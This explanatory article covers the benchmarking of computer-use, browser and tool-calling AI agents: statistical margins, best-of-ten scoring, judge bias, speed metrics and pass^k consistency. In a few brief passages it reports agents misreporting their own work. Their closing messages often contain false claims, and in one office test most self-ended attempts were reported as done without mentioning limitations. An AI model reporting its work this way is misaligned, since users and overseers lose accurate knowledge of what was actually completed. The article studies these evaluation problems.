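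Another reason the lab tests agents centrally is that outside users kept their own versions of the benchmark, and some modified tasks to get higher scores. To earn a verified entry, a developer now gives the lab the agent's code, and the lab runs it and reports the result. Developers at a "trusted institution" can instead submit records of their own run. The public table has no column showing which method produced each result.

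This makes it hard for a developer to report an invented score or one from altered tasks. The board also lists each agent's step budget, whether the agent could write code, and whether it chose among several attempts. The lab publishes the records of verified runs, so anyone can check them for mistakes.

Several problems remain:

- A developer can train a model on the tasks or on close copies of them, since they have been public since 2024. Epoch AI rates the risk of such contamination as medium.
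- A developer can try many versions of an agent in private and submit the one that did best.
- A faulty checker gives the same wrong result whoever runs it.
- Two entries may cover slightly different tasks. An agent with 83.4% on 361 tasks would drop to 81.6% if it attempted the eight Google Drive tasks and failed them all.

### Holo3 against Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5

The name Holo3-35B-A3B means that the model has 35 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active at a time, according to H Company's model card, *Holo3 35B A3B*. This keeps its running costs low. H Company's launch post, *Holo3* (2026), reported a score of 77.8% at about $1.80 per million output tokens, and 78.85% for a larger version. H Company called the larger model's result a new state of the art at a fraction of the cost of models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Price per token is only a rough guide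 to the price of a finished task, because models differ in how many tokens they use. H Company did not report the time per task.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official board from 7 August, lists Holo3-35B-A3B at 80.4%, averaged over two runs. That is 2.6 points above H Company's own figure, so there is no sign that the company exaggerated. But the board has no entry for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, so it can't be used to confirm H Company's comparison. The strongest general models on it are Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%, each from a single run. Both ran under the same main conditions as Holo3, with a 100-step limit and no separate channel for writing code.

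If we treat each score as a single independent run on 361 tasks, the standard error of the difference between Holo3 and Claude Opus 5 is

√( 0.804 × 0.196 / 361 + 0.834 × 0.166 / 361 ) = 2.9 points

which makes the 95% interval 5.6 points either way. The non-inferiority rule then gives these verdicts:

| Holo3 minus | Difference | 95% interval | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
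| Claude Opus 5 | −3.0 | −8.6 to +2.6 | Match not shown | Match within the margin |
| Claude Fable 5 | −5.6 | −11.0 to −0.2 | Match not shown | Match not shown |

Holo3 does match Claude Opus 5 at a margin of 10 points, but this is a weak result, because a user who accepts that margin accepts a rise in failures from about 17% of tasks to about 27%. At a margin of 5 points, which more users would tolerate, the result is inconclusive. Holo3 is measurably behind Claude Fable 5, though only just, and the gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to 11 points.

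The benchmark can at least detect larger differences. Holo3 scored 8.3 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's 72.1%, with an interval of about 2 to 14 points. If the true gap between Holo3 and Claude Opus 5 is 3 points, an evaluator would need about 2,800 tasks of this kind to show that they match within 5 points.

### Standard deviations of 0.0 and 2.2

The board lists a standard deviation of 2.2 points for Holo3 and 0.0 for both Claude models. Each Claude model has only one score, and the standard deviation of a single score is zero however much the agent would vary if it ran again. The zeros therefore don't show that the Claude models are more consistent than Holo3, and a blank cell would make it clearer that their variation wasn't measured.

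In OSWorld-Verified's table of models that work from the screen alone, 55 of the 68 entries rest on one run. Of the 17 entries above 50%, only Holo3 has more than one run. Some variation between runs is still visible in Claude Sonnet 4's results, which were 43.9% with a limit of 50 steps and 41.4% with a limit of 100. Extra steps shouldn't make an agent worse, so the drop is probably chance.

Two runs are too few to estimate run-to-run variation well. If run scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 2.2 points from two runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 1 to 70 points. But if the 361 tasks are independent and the average score is 80.4%, the standard deviation can be at most 2.1 points, which happens when every task has the same 80.4% chance of success. It is smaller if the agent reliably passes some tasks and reliably fails others. Holo3's true standard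 deviation is therefore probably below 2.2 points, unless something that affects many tasks at once, such as the speed of the machines, changed between the two runs.

Agent S3, an earlier agent from Simular, the company behind Sai, provides a much better measurement of run-to-run variation. With GPT-5 as its model, it averaged 62.6% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, though ten runs are compatible with a true standard deviation of about 1.0 to 2.7. If Holo3 varies by 1.5 points too, counting its second run properly only narrows the interval against Claude Opus 5 from [−8.6, +2.6] to about [−8.2, +2.2], because the task-sampling error remains.

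Comparing the models task by task would help more, and the public records make it possible, but it would probably still not show that the gap is within the 5-point margin. With an average gap of 3 points, that would require the two models' results to differ on no more than about 13 of the 361 tasks. A standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that Agent S3's own results differ on roughly 60 tasks from one run to the next.

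### One attempt or the best of ten

Agent S3 also appears on the board with a score of 69.9%, again with GPT-5, but this version attempts each task ten times and submits one attempt. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. One model summarises what each attempt changed on the computer, and a judge model compares the ten summaries and chooses which attempt to submit. The judge has no access to the checker's result, so the score reflects the ability of the whole system.

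In the paper, the extra 7.3 points come from the 159 of 361 tasks on which some of the ten attempts succeeded and others failed. The judge picked a successful attempt on 78.4% of them, or about 125. The total score of 69.9% is about 252 successes, so all ten attempts must have succeeded on roughly 128 tasks and all ten must have failed on the remaining 74. A perfect judge would have scored about 79.5%, which is pass@10, the share of tasks on which at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

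| What the score counts | Agent S3 with GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| One attempt per task, averaged over ten runs | 62.6% |
| The best of ten complete runs (expected from a standard deviation of 1.5) | about 65% |
| One of ten attempts at each task, chosen by the judge | 69.9% |
| Any success in ten attempts (pass@10) | about 79.5% |

Someone could truthfully describe any of the last three as a "best of ten" result.

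Choosing the best of several attempts can make a small model look nearly as good as a larger one. GPT-5 Mini, a cheaper version of GPT-5, scored 49.8% with single attempts and 60.2% with the best of ten. The second score is only 2.4 points below GPT-5's single-attempt score of 62.6%. When both models get the same number of attempts, GPT-5 Mini trails by 12.8 points with one attempt and 9.7 points with ten.

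The extra attempts also cancel the savings that attract people to small models. With GPT-5, one attempt cost $0.72 on average, so ten cost $7.20 before any judging. Even if all ten run at the same time, summarising and judging them adds about 11 minutes to an attempt that takes about 15. The method also needs a separate copy of the computer for each attempt, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that attempts can still interfere with one another through shared services such as email or a shopping cart. It therefore suits tasks like editing a spreadsheet, where each attempt can change its own copy, better than tasks like sending an email, where ten attempts could send ten emails.

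The official board marks multi-rollout entries in a "Multi-rollout" column and leaves them out of the table that lists Holo3 and the Claude models. People can easily drop the label when they copy a score into an announcement.

### Whether the ranking carries over to other work

Whether a model that does well on this leaderboard will do well on a buyer's own tasks depends partly on what the benchmark tests. Epoch AI went through every OSWorld task to find out. Most are simple, with a median of six actions, and only about 12% need more than 20. About 15% need only a terminal, the window for typed commands, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short programs. Many instructions are so vague that guessing the intended meaning is the hardest part. A higher score may therefore come from better programming or better guessing rather than greater skill with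 a screen and mouse.

Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, even after the 2025 repair. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran into the same problem. They inspected 35 attempts that their judge had chosen and the checker had failed, and considered 23 of them correct. Another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites, and the lab changed about 10% of the instructions between the repair and Epoch AI's review. Holo3's entry on the board is dated April 2026 and the two Claude models' entries are dated August, so the models may not have faced quite the same test. Holo3 and Claude Opus 5 are 11 tasks apart, while each of these problems affects about 36 tasks.

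Task length also affects the comparison. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on OSWorld-Verified, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its partial score on the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0 was 19 points below Sonnet 4.6's.

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., ICLR 2026) provides the most direct evidence about real users. Participants set up a virtual computer with the programs, websites or files they wanted and typed in a task. Two anonymous agents attempted it on identical machines. The participant watched both recordings, voted for the better agent or a tie, and marked whether each had done the task correctly. After filtering, the study had 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents. Most participants were paid. The researchers converted the votes into chess-style Elo ratings, where a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time.

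The table sets four of the agents beside their OSWorld-Verified scores with a limit of 50 steps, the same limit as in the study:

| Agent | OSWorld-Verified | Marked correct by users | Elo rating | Rank among 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | 52.0% | 1167 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.8% | 52.3% | 1140 | 2 |
| CoAct-1 | 56.4% | 41.8% | 1043 | 5 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 34.1% | 38.5% | 1023 | 6 |

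CoAct-1, which writes code as well as using the screen, led OSWorld-Verified when the board opened. It scored 12.5 points above Claude Sonnet 4 there (interval about 5 to 20), but 10 points below it on users' tasks (interval about 21 below to level). Its lead clearly did not carry over to users' tasks, though its exact rank on them is uncertain because it received only 110 votes.

Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to CoAct-1 writing code for tasks that needed ordinary clicking. The format may also have counted against it, because people judged screen recordings, which did not show errors made in code. The tasks also differed from OSWorld's. A language model classified 79.3% of a sample of 1,000 as dissimilar, although it was told to count a task as similar only if it was very close to an existing one.

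The paper's phrase "striking ranking reversals" overstates how much the order changes among the agents other than CoAct-1. The paper compares five of these agents across several benchmarks. On its leaderboard, the only change from the OSWorld order is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5, a specialised model from ByteDance, swap places. A chart in the same paper puts UI-TARS-1.5 one place lower, behind OpenAI's Operator.

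When both agents had done a task correctly, people did not consistently prefer the one that took less time or fewer steps. Correctness influenced their votes far more. But these participants were watching an experiment, and someone who waits for an agent all day, or pays for its time, may care more about speed.

The study predates Holo3, so it does not include the model. Its explanation for CoAct-1 does not apply directly either, because Holo3's entry had no separate coding channel. But H Company writes in *Holo3.1* (2026), its announcement of the next version, that as customers used Holo3, it repeatedly saw that strong performance in one setting did not necessarily carry over to another. Holo3 had difficulty on phones and in other companies' harnesses.

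Holo3.1 was meant to fix this. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, the 35-billion-parameter model rose from 67% to 79.3%. The interval for that gain is about 1 to 24 points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. H Company also reports an improvement of more than 25% over Holo3 in its own browser product, HoloTab, but gives no underlying scores and does not say whether the figure means percentage points. If the gain is close to that large, Holo3's score on OSWorld-Verified was a poor guide to how well it worked in HoloTab.

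The fastest versions of Holo3.1 are compressed copies that run on a customer's own hardware. H Company measured them at about two points below the full model on OSWorld. Compression and a better harness together cut the average time per step from 6.8 to 3.3 seconds on a small Nvidia computer. Many users would accept that trade, but two points is a large part of a 5-point margin, so an evaluator should test the compressed copy if the customer will run it.

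## Browser models on live websites: judging success and measuring speed

OSWorld's tasks run on virtual computers that the evaluators control, so a program can check the result. Many fast action models work only in a web browser, and their makers usually test them on real websites. Evaluators cannot inspect an airline's or a shop's database, and the site may change between runs, so a person or another language model has to judge from a recording whether the agent succeeded. Companies that sell browser models also advertise their speed, but the figures measure different things.

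### Three hundred tasks on sites that keep changing

The usual test is Online-Mind2Web, which Xue, Qi and colleagues introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025). It has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. One task is to list used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012 by price. A person needs at most five steps for 83 of the tasks, six to ten for 143, and more than ten for the other 74.

The researchers built it because they doubted the success rates of nearly 90% that companies were reporting on WebVoyager, an older test with only 15 websites. They wrote a crude agent that typed a query into Google and clicked on a result. It solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22 of 100 on the new benchmark. Human graders then checked six other agents on all 300 tasks. Four scored between 28% and 31%, including Browser Use, whose makers had claimed one of the results near 90%. Anthropic's Claude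 Computer Use 3.7 scored 56.3% and OpenAI's Operator 61.3%. However, the agents ran under unequal conditions. The open-source agents were limited to 25 steps and Claude 3.7 to 50, while Operator's recordings often ran to more than 100 screenshots.

Live websites make the test realistic, but tasks can stop working as the sites change. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web collection of 2023, 47% were impossible or had an outdated solution. They promised to replace broken tasks with others of similar difficulty, so two agents tested a year apart may not have faced the same 300 tasks. Even an unchanged task can become easier or harder. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) gives the example of checking whether a restaurant has a table on 1 August 2025. The answer changes from day to day, and after that date nobody can complete the task. Yutori's own test, Navi-Bench,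 fills in a suitable date when the run starts, so the task doesn't expire, but a website redesign can still affect it.

Evaluators also differ in how they treat blocked or broken sites. *FocusMem* (2026), a paper on memory for browser agents, excludes inaccessible tasks and counts a task as failed if the agent hasn't stopped within 15 steps. Suppose an agent completes 168 of 300 tasks and 20 of the others are inaccessible. Its success rate is 56% if those 20 count as failures and 60% if they are excluded. A seller who compares a new model with a rival's published score could gain four percentage points this way without anyone noticing.

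### What the judge does to a comparison

Human grading is slow, so Online-Mind2Web comes with an automatic judge called WebJudge. A language model first lists the task's requirements. It then rates each screenshot for relevance and keeps the useful ones. Finally, it reads the requirements, those screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded. WebJudge ignores the agent's closing message because it often includes false claims. It is also strict about search filters, so an agent fails if it selects "2+" beds when the user wants exactly two.

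Yutori published both kinds of score when it launched its first browser agent, Navigator, in November 2025:

| Agent | Human graders | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator (model n1) | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

Human graders scored Gemini 2.5 Computer Use 14 points higher than Claude 4.5, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 22 points. The automatic judge scored it 2 points lower, with an interval from about −10 to +6. If Gemini were the fast model and Claude 4.5 the reference model, the human scores would show that the fast model is no more than 5 points worse, but the automatic scores would not.

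The judge doesn't explain the whole swing. According to Yutori's footnotes, Claude 4.5's human score comes from Google's announcement of the Gemini model, and its automatic score from a run by Yutori. The two scores therefore come from different runs, probably in different harnesses, which alone can change results considerably. Claude 4.0 has 61.0% and 47.7% in this table but 40.0% on *Browser-Use*, a page of Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard that tests models in the open-source Browser Use harness.

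Gemini and Operator can be compared more directly because all four of their scores come from the benchmark's official leaderboard. Gemini leads by 7.7 points with human graders but trails by 1.0 point with the automatic judge.

Yutori also asked people to compare the agents' results on jobs from Scouts, its web-monitoring product. People preferred Navigator's result to Gemini 2.5's in 79.4% of comparisons and to Claude 4.5's in 53.4%. Claude 4.5 was the closest rival on these jobs, although it has the lowest human score in the table. Yutori concluded that earlier benchmarks had probably underrated Claude 4.5.

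Xue and colleagues had people and WebJudge grade the same recordings, so differences in the scores come from the grader. Human graders put Operator 5.0 points ahead of Claude 3.7. WebJudge put it 12.1 points ahead when running on GPT-4o and 11.0 points ahead when running on o4-mini, another OpenAI model. The published rates show that, with o4-mini, WebJudge undercounted Claude's successes more than Operator's. It rejected 29 of Operator's successes and accepted 20 of its failures, while for Claude 3.7 it rejected 40 successes and accepted only 13 failures.

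Judges are usually evaluated by how often they agree with human graders, but this measure would not have revealed the problem. WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with them at similar rates for both agents, on 83.7% of Operator's runs and 82.3% of Claude 3.7's. Agreement also depends on the agents being judged. *WebRetriever* (2026) reports 97% agreement for a newer judge, NavEval, which also examines the requests that a page sends while the agent uses it. But the three agents in that comparison succeed on only about 30% of tasks, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would already agree with human graders about 70% of the time. *Ego2Web* (2026) found the same effect with other judges. Their agreement with humans was high for agents that mostly fail, and high agreement was harder to achieve for stronger agents. NavEval may well be better than WebJudge, but a test on strong agents would be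 more convincing.

The judge's instructions also affect the measured gap between agents. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of two agents, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on 300 tasks from four other benchmarks. The Claude agent led by 8.33 points when a judge was asked whether each task had probably succeeded, but by 1.33 points when the judge was asked whether the recording supported success. With two other judges, the lead shrank less, by about 1 and 2 points when the judge saw only the final screenshot.

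One of their examples shows how a record can hide a real difference between agents. The task was to select the product in the second row and second column of a page. Qwen clicked on the second product in the first row, and Claude clicked on the correct one. The record given to the judge did not link positions on the page to products, so the judge passed both agents under one instruction and failed both under the other. Once the researchers added that link, the judge passed only Claude.

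A correction that makes each model's score more accurate can still worsen the estimate of the gap between them. In one test, the judge underestimated Qwen by 6.5 points and Claude by 5.8, so its estimate of the gap was off by only 0.7. After a standard correction, it underestimated Qwen by 1.5 points and overestimated Claude by 5.4. Both scores were closer to the truth, but the estimated gap was off by 6.9 points.

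Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the gap directly. People grade both agents on a random sample of tasks, the judge grades both on every task, and the estimate is

gap = human gap on the sample + *β* × (judge's gap on all tasks − judge's gap on the sample)

The weight *β* comes from regressing the human differences on the judge's differences within the sample. Suppose people find a gap of 12 points on 50 sampled tasks, while the judge finds a gap of 10 on those tasks and only 4 on the full set. The sample apparently contains too many tasks that suit the leading agent. With *β* = 0.6, the estimate falls to 12 + 0.6 × (4 − 10) = 8.4 points. A judge that is consistently too generous to one agent doesn't bias this estimate, because the error appears in both of the judge's gaps and cancels.

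In the study, this method was more accurate than using the same 50 pairs of human grades alone, but 50 pairs is still a small sample for a claim about a 5-point margin. If two equally good agents get different results on 30% of tasks, the human grades alone give an interval of about ±15 points. How much the correction can narrow that interval depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human grades.

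### Graders outside the company, and a judge adapted inside it

Yutori apparently graded its own agent more strictly than outsiders did, even though a company has reason to be lenient with its own product. It first scored the next model, Navigator n1.5, at 94.5%. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) later replaced this with 97.3%, from an evaluation by the benchmark's creators at Ohio State University and the data company Careerflow. This cut the failure rate by about half, from 5.5% to 2.7%. The post doesn't explain the change, which could come from different verdicts on the same recordings or from a new run. The original score can't be a count from one run of 300 tasks, since 283 successes would give 94.3% and 284 would give 94.7%. Yutori may have averaged several results or left some tasks out.

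The same post ranks n1.5 above GPT-5.4, which has 92.8%. OpenAI reported that score itself, and it belongs to the leaderboard's separate list of automatic evaluations. The 4.5-point lead is much smaller than the 14-point gap between the human and automatic scores of Yutori's first Navigator, so it is weak evidence that n1.5 is the better model. Yutori notes the differences in method in its footnotes.

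Browser Use, which makes an open-source harness and its own models, changed the judge so that it sees the page's underlying structure as well as screenshots. The company's model BU 1.0 mostly reads a text version of that structure and takes screenshots only when it needs them. It can therefore use content that never appears in a screenshot, and a judge that sees only screenshots would miss that evidence. Zunic's *Speed Matters* explains the change and reports a score of 65.7%.

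The change is reasonable, but it makes BU 1.0's score hard to compare with the rival models' scores, which range from 48% to 59% under the automatic judge in Yutori's table. Some of BU 1.0's advantage may come from the extra evidence, which could lead the judge to count doubtful cases as successes. Browser Use could settle this by running the adapted judge on recordings of the rival agents.

### Four measures of speed

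A company can describe an agent's speed by the time the model takes per step, the number of steps, the time from the start of a task to the end, or the time spent for each task solved. They are related as follows:

time per attempt = number of steps × (model time per step + browser time per step)

time per solved task = average time per attempt / success rate

Cost per solved task is likewise the average cost per attempt divided by the success rate. The averages must include failed attempts, which are often the longest. Xue and colleagues found that failed runs of Browser Use, Claude 3.7 and Operator took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones.

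Browser Use's advertising mixes up two of these measures. In *Speed Matters*, Zunic writes that BU 1.0 completes a task in 68 seconds on average, compared with 225 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and 330 for OpenAI's model. Zunic's *The Fastest Web Agent in the World* labels the same figures "pure LLM inference time", which excludes the time web pages take to load and respond.

If the second description is right, BU 1.0's speed advantage over whole tasks is smaller. At about 3 seconds per step, its 68 seconds is roughly 23 steps. If the browser adds 2.5 seconds to each step and all the agents take 23 steps, BU 1.0 needs about 125 seconds and Gemini about 280, so the ratio drops from 3.3 to about 2.3. Zunic advertises "6x", "4x" and "2x" improvements on one page, but none of the listed rivals is six times slower than BU 1.0, even counting only model time.

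Mean and median step times can also give different speed ratios. In November 2025, Yutori reported that Navigator's median step was 2.7 times faster than Gemini 2.5's. Two months later, Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1* (2026) gave mean step times of 3.6 seconds for Navigator and 6.2 seconds for Gemini 2.5, a ratio of 1.7. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but the mean is the right figure for estimating task time because users have to wait for the slowest steps, and the median ignores how long those take. Yutori also concluded that its model finishes tasks faster, but did not publish the number of steps or the time per task.

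Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) calculates "time per task" in yet another way, by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by the model's usual writing speed. The company, which tests AI models independently, states that this is not how long its runs took.

Fewer steps can matter more than faster ones. Browser Use's stronger agent, bu-ultra, takes longer over each step than a small model does, but it needs far fewer of them. Yue (2026), in *Browser Agent Benchmark*, reports that it gets through about 14 tasks an hour and GPT-5 about 6, on a set of 100 hard browser tasks. Yue, in *What LLM model should I use for Browser Use?*, later added Claude Fable 5, at 6 minutes 53 seconds per task. If each agent does one task at a time, the times per solved task are:

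| Agent | Success rate | Time per attempt | Time per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| bu-ultra | 78.0% | about 4.3 min | about 5.5 min |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | 6.9 min | 8.6 min |
| GPT-5 | 52.4% | about 10 min | about 19 min |

This is a good result for bu-ultra as a product, but it doesn't show that its success rate is within 5 points of Claude Fable 5's. With 100 tasks, the interval for the 2-point difference is about 11 points either way. Browser Use also ran the two models in different harnesses. It ran Claude Fable 5 in its open-source program and bu-ultra in its paid service, which has extra tools for getting past websites' bot checks. The company has since moved to a benchmark of 180 longer tasks. In October 2026, its own agent averaged 72.9 points out of 100 on that benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol led with 79.6.

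### A faster model that takes longer

An invented example shows how a faster model can be the slower choice. The browser adds 2 seconds to every step for both models.

| | Fast model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Model time per step | 2 s | 5 s |
| Steps per attempt | 40 | 18 |
| Time per attempt | 160 s | 126 s |
| Success rate | 60% | 80% |
| Time per solved task | 267 s | 158 s |
| Cost per step | $0.004 | $0.015 |
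| Cost per solved task | $0.27 | $0.34 |

The seller can truthfully advertise the fast model as 2.5 times faster per step, but the buyer waits about 70% longer for each solved task. To match the slower model's time per solved task at the same success rate, the fast model would have to finish in about 24 steps. It is still cheaper, so a buyer who runs jobs overnight might prefer it.

A real model can also write fewer tokens per task and still take longer. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, timed many agents on the same equipment, using 50 tasks from OSWorld. At its lowest reasoning setting, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote fewer than half as many tokens per task as at the medium setting, but it took 492 seconds instead of 268. It kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations, and made 56 model calls instead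 of 33. It also scored 33.6% instead of 57.6%. Yutori's later Navigator n2 is cheap, but in the same study it took 225 to 331 seconds per task, compared with 86 for Claude Opus 5 at low effort.

Cost per solved task can favour models that solve only the easy tasks. On Princeton's leaderboard for 2025 models, DeepSeek V3 solved 97 of the Online-Mind2Web tasks for $36.82, or $0.38 each. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 120 for $1,577, or about $13 each. DeepSeek V3 is clearly the better deal for anyone who can accept its failures. If the extra successes are needed, Claude's additional 23 cost about $67 each. Whether that is too much depends on what a person would charge to do those tasks.

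The calculation also holds only if somebody notices the failures and trying again helps, and neither is certain. In Artificial Analysis's office test, agents lost points on 400 attempts that they had ended themselves, and in 349 of these they reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items the model got wrong on every attempt. A buyer should therefore add the cost of checking each result and repairing the bad ones.

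### Where the time goes

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed every part of two desktop agents' work on 39 OSWorld tasks. In Agent S2, planning the next action took 53% of the time and reviewing the last one took another 34%. In GTA1, which drafts several actions at once and has a model choose among them, planning and choosing took 97%. Taking screenshots and carrying out the actions took less than 4% in either agent. For agents built like these, a faster model would speed up almost the whole task, provided it didn't need more steps.

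Later steps take longer, up to three times as long as the first ones, because these agents send the model the history of all previous steps each time. An agent that takes twice as many steps can therefore need more than twice the time, although caching the repeated part of the prompt can reduce this slowdown.

Abhyankar and colleagues worked out the shortest sequence of actions for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks and concluded that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as they need. This range overstates the waste on successful tasks, because the underlying score also penalises steps on failed ones. But in one case, GTA1 spent 27 minutes and $8.47 in a single loop of clicks in the wrong place while trying to make Bing the default search engine.

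Taking fewer steps can therefore make an agent faster. Yutori let Navigator n1.5 read a page's code directly, which cut one data-collection task from 22 steps to 5. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes a small Microsoft model that costs the same per token as its competitor UI-TARS-1.5-7B but is cheaper per task because it finishes in half the steps.

Returning screenshots sooner can make an agent slower. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from about 2.5 seconds to a few hundredths of a second, and GPT-6 Astra's average task time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. Some screenshots now arrived before a menu or window had opened, so the agent had to wait and look again.

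### When every agent scores 98%

Speed and price are easiest to compare between agents that do the work equally well, and several models now have almost perfect scores on some browser tests. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis published results for 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, counting partial credit. Most of the points they lost were on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100%, Astra 99.9% and Terra 99.6%.

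An attempt costs $0.17 with Terra and $2.90 with Claude Opus 5.5. Because the models tie, a buyer with office work of this difficulty would gain almost nothing by paying 17 times as much. But the test cannot show which model would do better on harder work, because all three can do nearly all of its tasks. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder and found no fair way to separate the top models.

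A benchmark at its ceiling can't reliably separate a better agent from a worse one, so a match is easy to show. In drug trials, this problem is called a lack of assay sensitivity. If two agents each complete 98% of 300 tasks, the confidence interval for their difference extends only about 2 points either way, well inside a 5-point margin.

Aggarwal and colleagues found that two models that tied on one set of tasks differed widely on a harder set. On their 50 OSWorld tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort and GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting both scored 91.6% and took 127 seconds per task, with Gemini costing $0.11 and Astra $0.71. On 52 tasks from the harder OSWorld 2.0, Gemini scored 35.3% and Astra 76.9%. Raising Gemini's reasoning effort to medium increased its score to 59.9%, still 17 points behind Astra, and its average time to 34 minutes per task, compared with Astra's 21.

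## Tool-calling benchmarks and consistency across repeated attempts

Many agents never use a screen and instead call *tools*, which are functions in other programs that do things like look up an order or issue a refund. A company that uses such an agent for customer service will give it the same kinds of request thousands of times, so it matters whether an agent that succeeded once will succeed again. The success rate alone doesn't show this, because two agents with the same rate can differ greatly in how reliably they repeat a success.

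### A simulated customer, a database and a policy

The best-known family of tool-calling benchmarks began with *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from the customer-service AI company Sierra. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each task combines four things:

- A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. If only one of these is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money.
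- A database holds the orders, products and customer accounts. The agent can read or change it only through tools.
- A policy document sets the rules. For example, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once.
- When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct end state and checks that the agent's messages contain the required facts. In the water-bottle task, the return must be the only change, and the agent must have told the customer both possible savings.

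The agent gets 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. This scoring is quick and objective, but it can miss policy violations. If an agent issued the return without asking the customer to confirm it, the agent would violate the policy and still score 1.

The database always gives the same response to the same call, but the agent and the simulated customer are language models whose output is partly random. An agent may therefore fail because it made a mistake or because the simulated customer took the conversation in an awkward direction. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked every task with a low success rate to remove ambiguous instructions.

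Some faults remained in a later version, τ²-bench. The Chinese developer Z.ai says in its model card *GLM 5* that it adjusted the prompts because the simulated customer sometimes ended conversations too early. It also applied Anthropic's proposed corrections to the airline tasks. Such repairs can affect scores more than the choice of model does. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 52.8% on the original airline tasks and 71.8% on a cleaned version. As with OSWorld 2.0, scores are comparable only within one version.

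τ²-bench also added a telecom section in which the customer can call tools too, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains. This imitates technical support, where the agent has to guide someone through steps on their own device. It also gives the simulated customer more ways to affect the result. A further successor, τ³-bench, has a banking section that is still difficult. The six scores in *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) range from 39% to 55%.

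### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

When an agent attempts the same task *k* times, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. With *k* = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

Suppose that an agent makes *m* attempts at each task and succeeds *c* times on a given task. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, Yao and colleagues estimate the two metrics as

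pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

If a model succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four attempts contain only successes, so the task contributes 15/70, or 21%, to pass^4. It contributes 100% to pass@4, because only two attempts failed and any set of four must include a success. Raising the observed success rate of 6/8 to the fourth power gives 32%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average.

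The two metrics separate agents that a success rate cannot:

| Agent | Success rate | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 70% of tasks | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Solves every task 70% of the time | 70% | 0.7⁴ = 24% | 1 − 0.3⁴ = 99% |

Across many varied requests, the two agents fail equally often. But a company can learn which requests the first agent can't handle and send those to its staff. With the second agent, any request may fail, even one it handled correctly before.

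Real agents fall between these extremes. In *The test your agent never took*, LayerLens, which sells evaluation software, reports results from Microsoft's Thinkingbox benchmark, in which agents attempted 507 business workflows 20 times each. The strongest model succeeded on 65.36% of single attempts and completed 25.25% of the workflows all 20 times (pass^20). If every workflow had the same 65.36% chance of success, pass^20 would have been about 0.02%. The model is therefore very reliable on some workflows and much weaker on others.

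The choice of metric can also change which model looks better. Toolathlon is a suite of 108 tasks in which agents work across several of 32 applications, such as Google Calendar, Notion and BigQuery, with 604 tools between them, according to its paper, *The Tool Decathlon*. The benchmark's leaderboard, also titled *The Tool Decathlon*, had these results in March 2026:

| Model | Success rate | pass@3 | pass^3 |
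|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 40.7% | 51.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 35.2% | 54.6% | 16.7% |

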